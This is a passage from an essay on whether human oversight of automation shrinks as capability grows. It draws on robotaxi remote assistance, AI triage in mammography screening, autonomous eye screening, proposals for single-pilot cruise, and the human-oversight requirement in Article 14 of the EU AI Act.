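At Level 3, the maker takes on liability but still relies on a driver who may be slow to take over. Drive Pilot gave the driver about ten seconds, and someone who has been reading email may need much of that time to understand what is happening. Bainbridge described this problem of operators taking over without a clear picture of the situation. A robotaxi avoids this problem by stopping safely when it can't continue, although it may then block the road until help arrives.

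Governments can also decide whether a car needs a human supervisor. California requires separate permits for testing cars with a safety driver, testing them without one and offering them to the public. In October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, struck a woman in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the crash. Cruise could still test cars in California with a safety driver.

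After the suspension, Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide and returned to the road in 2024 with people behind the wheel. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. The software was no less capable after the suspension than the day before, but it now needed a human driver. A company or regulator can therefore restore supervision all at once, even if it was removed in steps.

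Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside can take over. In December 2026 Musk said the company would sell a few to the public that month. Tesla's staff currently move stuck vehicles remotely, and the software that would let owners do so isn't finished, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). If a regulator decided these cars needed a safety driver, Tesla couldn't simply put someone in the seat.

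### From the driver's seat to a remote centre

People still help driverless cars. When a car encounters a confusing situation, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a question to a remote worker, who looks through its cameras and replies. The car keeps driving or waits safely in the meantime.

Most companies distinguish this from remote driving. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), an executive of the driverless truck company Aurora told Senator Edward Markey that its remote staff could only offer advice, and that a truck would follow it only if it could do so safely. Waymo's letter to Markey describes similar limits. Waymo has a tool that lets staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training. Tesla's staff have more control, according to its letter. As a last resort,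 they can take over a car that has stopped or nearly stopped and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

Cruise gave the clearest figures on how often cars need such help. In November 2023, after press reports about its remote staff, it said that its cars requested assistance every four to five miles and received it for 2 to 4 per cent of their driving time. It had about one remote worker for every 15 to 20 cars. These figures are consistent, since 20 cars that each needed help 3 per cent of the time would take up 60 per cent of one worker's time. Cruise added that its cars often requested help before it was clear they needed it, and solved many of the problems without it.

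Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. It does not report how often the cars ask for help. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one worker for every three cars, though they have since relaxed the rule. Human Progress takes Waymo's ratio as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without asking for help.

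The ratio rules out the idea that remote staff are secretly driving the cars, but the cars could still be requesting help often. Waymo's cars were driving about four million miles a week, and 70 workers on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or one hour for about every 340 miles. A worker who spent 30 seconds on each request could answer 120 an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles. The real rate may be far lower, but the ratio doesn't show that Waymo's cars request help less often than Cruise's did.

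None of the seven companies Markey asked would disclose how often remote staff intervene, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo did say that software improvements had "materially reduced" the number of requests for help per mile, and that it expected further declines. It also said that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. If so, coupling holds most straightforwardly in this part of the car industry, because each improvement after Waymo removed the driver meant that the car needed a little less human help.

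The workload of remote staff can still limit how many cars a company can run. Zoox says in its letter that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and will take robotaxis out of service if the staff can't keep up. A software company could similarly limit how many AI agents run at once so that its staff can answer all their questions properly.

The staff can also be wrong. In one case the NTSB investigated, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Waymo's cars can reject unsafe advice, but a car that requests help because it can't interpret the scene may have little basis for rejecting the answer. The worker has only seconds to interpret a scene that the car's sensors have been tracking all along.

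Moving people from the seat to a remote centre also changes which errors they can catch. An attentive safety driver can brake for a cyclist the car hasn't detected. Waymo's remote workers don't watch the cars continuously and hear about a problem only if the car detects it, so they mostly can't catch errors like this. But they also don't have to do what people did so badly in the IIHS studies, which was to watch a car that rarely needed their help.

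When a car is confident but wrong, the main remaining human check is review after the fact. Companies inspect their own logs, and American regulators require them to report crashes. But they don't have to report their mileage, and Waymo was the only company whose mileage IIHS could use, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for the others. Even for Waymo, researchers had to read crash reports one by one to make a fair comparison, and IIHS warns that the present system can't continuously monitor a large expansion.

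## Human sign-off in medicine and aviation

Radiologists and airline pilots worked with automation long before anyone supervised an AI agent. In both professions, rules still require a qualified person to take responsibility for work that a machine could do at least partly on its own. The machines have improved a great deal, so how much people check them can't depend only on how good they are.

### A second radiologist only for risky scans

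Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently, because each finds cancers that the other misses. To test whether AI could select the mammograms that needed both readers, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the scans with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

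Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results in The Lancet:

| | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that came to light between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

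The difference in the first row is unlikely to be due to chance, but the one in the last row could be, since the data fit anything from 35 per cent fewer of these cancers to 18 per cent more.

Interim results had already shown a 44 per cent cut in radiologists' reading workload, a figure that *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also cites. If every scan in the ordinary group had two readings, that cut would leave an average of 1.12 readings per scan, so only about one scan in eight would have had a second reader. Radiologists still reviewed scans, and screening found a larger share of the cancers.

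The eye-tracking study of British readers suggests that the radiologists may still have become less alert to cancers in scans that the software scored as low risk. If so, the gains from AI support outweighed the loss.

The trial compared two complete arrangements, so it can't show how much the one remaining radiologist contributed to the result. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* used past scans to estimate what would happen if radiologists didn't read those that software scored from 1 to 5 out of 10. They would have read 54 per cent fewer scans and missed 1.6 per cent of the cancers that screening had found. In a programme that finds six cancers per 1,000 women, that would mean about ten missed cancers and 54,000 unread scans for every 100,000 women. At $10 a reading, having radiologists read those scans would cost more than $50,000 for each of the ten cancers found. A health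 service could reasonably choose either to keep or to drop those readings. The sample contained an unusually high share of cancers, though, so the percentages may be different in ordinary screening.

Hospitals can also use this kind of software to add a check without reducing human reading. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. A scan with a high enough AI score then went to a group discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The Swedish trial instead used the software to remove a check.

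### Software that works without a doctor

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI device that could give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. The trial behind the authorisation enrolled 900 people with diabetes. The software detected about 87 per cent of cases that were more than mild and cleared about 90 per cent of the other patients.

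IDx-DR isn't very capable by current standards, but its task suits autonomy. It tests for one disease in one group of patients. The disease usually develops slowly, so next year's test may catch a case that this year's missed, and the specialist can correct false alarms. Many people with diabetes also skip their yearly eye examination, so without the software they would often not be checked at all.

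Systems with broader abilities are mostly limited to giving advice. Most AI tools the FDA has authorised for radiology mark, measure or prioritise findings for a doctor, who still interprets the scan. This isn't always because the software is worse. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a commercial program that outperformed 61 per cent of 101 radiologists when it read mammograms on its own. But that comparison used research datasets, and in studies of ordinary screening, AI performed about as well as people.

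US law gives makers of other medical software a reason to limit their products to advising health professionals. It exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, but only if a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A program that suggests diagnoses to a doctor can therefore be easier to bring to market than one that gives the same diagnoses directly to patients.

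Autonomous reading of scans has begun on a small scale. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports on chest X-rays by itself when it classifies them as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to radiologists. Like the eye test, it does a small, well-defined part of a specialist's job. In medicine so far, a narrow task has been a better predictor of autonomy than general capability.

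### Demand for radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. In 2025, American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions, according to an article by Deena Mousa in the magazine Works in Progress. The average American radiologist earned about $520,000, 48 per cent more than in 2015, though most of that rise was inflation. European screening programmes are also short of radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

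One reason is that the number of scans can grow as fast as AI reduces the work per scan. Guidelines now recommend extending breast screening to women in their forties and early seventies. A programme that expanded from women aged 50 to 69 to those aged 40 to 74 would cover 35 years of life instead of 20. If there were equal numbers of women at each age, it would do 75 per cent more scans. With 44 per cent less reading per scan, its radiologists would do 98 per cent as much reading as before.

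High demand for radiologists is evidence that AI hasn't replaced them, but not that they check its work well. Radiologists also carry out procedures, choose which scans to order and discuss results with other doctors. A hospital could employ more of them for this other work while each spent less time checking what the software had marked.

### Flying with one pilot at the controls

In June 1965, an autopilot handled the touchdown of a British European Airways passenger flight from Paris to London. Airliners can now land automatically in fog too thick for a pilot to land by eye, yet they still carry two pilots. The crew still has to choose the airport, set up the landing system and take over if it fails.

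European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Between 2019 and 2022, Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to allow one pilot at the controls during cruise while the other rests. Travel Tomorrow reported that such flights could begin as soon as 2027 or 2028.

EASA commissioned a study of the idea. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that it was not currently possible to demonstrate that these flights would be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. The problems mostly concern things that the second pilot does besides flying:

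| What a second pilot does | What happens when that pilot is resting |
|---|---|
| Notices if the first pilot falls ill | A simulation suggested that a colleague notices in about 90 seconds on average. Available sensors are less accurate, especially when the illness is subtle. |
| Checks the first pilot's decisions | In a simulator, a lone pilot made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to. The crew corrected it only after the second pilot came back. |
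| Helps in an emergency | Grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. Most pilots in one experiment found it hard to follow a rule that kept the newly woken pilot out of decisions. |
| Lets the first pilot leave the seat | Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks, and the solo stretches would last up to two and a half hours. |

Autopilots can already fly an aircraft at cruise, so making them fly better would solve few of these problems. The proposal needs machines that can supervise a pilot by noticing when the pilot is unwell or has made a bad decision, and better automated flying doesn't automatically bring that ability.

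The study doesn't show that flying with one pilot at the controls is more dangerous. The manufacturers hadn't given the researchers details of some of the planned systems, so the researchers couldn't judge how well those would work. Some of the evidence also came from small experiments. In one, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been woken early, but that pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started.

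EASA had planned to decide on reduced-crew operations by 2027 but has since postponed the decision to 2030, Goytia (2025) reports in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. The agency now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit", with systems that reduce workload and monitor the crew's alertness, and to use it first on flights with two pilots. It will consider smaller crews only if that experience shows that the technology makes flying safer. Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, suggests that without regulators' support, projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly may not get beyond research for several years.

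The proposal is still under consideration. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation joined a campaign by pilots' unions against it. ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* says some airlines support the manufacturers, and accuses them of cutting costs at the expense of safety. The unions have jobs to protect, but their argument that pilots check each other's work is consistent with the study's findings.

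The savings may also be smaller than either side assumes. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and found no sign that regulators would do so. Airlines would still have to pay for new equipment, procedures and training. Competitive pressure on airlines to remove a pilot therefore depends partly on a separate rule about working hours.

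### What makes a person expensive to remove

The firm in the earlier purchasing agent example could drop a check as soon as it cost more than it saved. A hospital or airline has other costs to consider, and many of them don't fall when the automation improves.

Payment rules are the simplest reason a clinic might keep human sign-off. American insurers typically pay a separate fee for a doctor's interpretation of a scan. Suppose a clinic pays a radiologist $30 to read a scan and receives $35 from the insurer. If it let software read the scan alone, it would save $30 and lose $35, leaving it $5 worse off even if the software never made a mistake. Autonomous eye screening needed its own payment rule. American clinics got a billing code for it only in 2021, almost three years after the FDA authorised the IDx-DR test, and Medicare set a national price the following year.

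Liability works more like it does for cars. A patient can sue a radiologist who signs a report that misses a cancer. When software works alone, its maker is the obvious one to sue. The company behind IDx-DR accepted responsibility for the system's performance and took out malpractice insurance. A company that sells only advice can argue that the doctor should have caught the mistake, just as the maker of a level 2 car can argue that the driver should have.

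A new EU directive may weaken that incentive to keep a doctor involved. It makes companies liable for harm from defective software without requiring the victim to prove negligence, and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It covers software that advises as well as software that acts alone, so keeping a doctor involved may protect the maker less.

Certification puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove the person. An aircraft's certificate specifies how many pilots it needs, and an airline can't change that number by installing a better autopilot. In the United States, anyone who wants an exemption has to show that it would provide an equivalent level of safety, or at least wouldn't adversely affect safety.

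Flight records alone could hardly provide that proof for airliners, because fatal accidents are so rare. Suppose two-pilot flights have one fatal accident in every 5 million. As in the example of the 3,000 payments, an airline would need about 15 million flights with a smaller crew and no fatal accident to be 95 per cent confident that they were no more dangerous. At 1,000 flights a day, this would take 41 years. Regulators therefore have to judge the replacement for each of the second pilot's jobs, and one missing replacement can block the proposal.

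These rules can preserve a human check without making it effective. A clinic gets the same fee for a careful reading as for a hurried one, and Green's criticism of government policies that require human oversight applies here too. Certification better protects effective oversight because it involves assessing what the person contributes to safety.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a general version of such a requirement. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to allow effective oversight. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, although the experiments on doctors suggest that awareness alone gives weak protection.

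Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some policing, migration and border cases.

Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A maker that gave a system more autonomy could therefore need stronger oversight, which is the opposite of what coupling predicts. But a better model that made fewer errors might reduce the risks, and its maker could then argue for lighter oversight.

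None of this is in force yet. The high-risk rules were due to start applying to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or education, on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, a law amending the Act took effect on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the amendment postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws. The second group includes many medical devices. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU wanted companies to have technical standards and guidance before they had to comply.

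The delay lets companies deploy new systems for another year or more before Article 14's human oversight requirement applies. It leaves the article's wording intact, so it isn't evidence that the EU has given up on human oversight. EASA is writing separate AI rules for aviation.

### Whether the rules only delay the change

A believer in coupling could reply that all these rules only slow it down. Cockpit history supports this view. In the 1950s, a long-haul airliner might carry a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer as well as two pilots. Better equipment took over the work of the other three, and in 1981 a US presidential task force accepted two-person crews for new airliners. Pilots' unions had opposed that change as well.

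There is also more recent evidence that oversight is loosening. The Swedish trial removed the second radiologist from most scans, and its researchers suggest that health services consider doing the same. EASA's plans for AI have also grown more ambitious. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the agency's latest concept paper covers "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. However, the agency's first formal proposal for AI rules covers only systems that assist or cooperate with people.

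The removal of navigators and flight engineers from the cockpit is weaker support for removing a pilot than it first appears. Navigators and flight engineers mainly operated equipment, and new equipment could do that work. The second pilot also checks the first, and Rutten and colleagues found no technology that could fully replace that check. Two-person crews have lasted more than 40 years since the task force's decision, even though autopilots have improved greatly in that time.

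Regulators have also withdrawn permission to fly with fewer pilots. For four decades, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued exemptions that let people fly certain small Cessna Citation jets alone, although the jets' certificates require two pilots. The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) ended the practice in September. The agency had found falsified records and other violations among the companies that trained these pilots, and the jets had about twice the accident rate of similar Citations whose design allows for one pilot.

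In that comparison, the FAA counted accidents per aircraft, not per hour flown, so the hourly rates would be equal if the older jets each flew twice as many hours. Both groups also flew with one pilot, so the figures can't show how much safer a second pilot would have made the flights. *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* (Ryan, 2026) reports that industry groups have disputed the data, and that the FAA's head said in October that more training and changes to the aircraft might justify restoring the exemptions. But the aircraft hadn't become any less capable when the FAA brought back the second-pilot requirement.

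The requirement to show equivalent safety partly couples oversight to capability, since it lets a machine replace a person once it does that person's job equally well. But it prevents people from losing their role merely because the machine has improved at something else. If EASA approved solo cruising after testing replacements for the second pilot's checks, greater capability would have led to less human involvement, but only because regulators had decided what evidence to accept. Commercial pressure would better explain an approval without such replacements.
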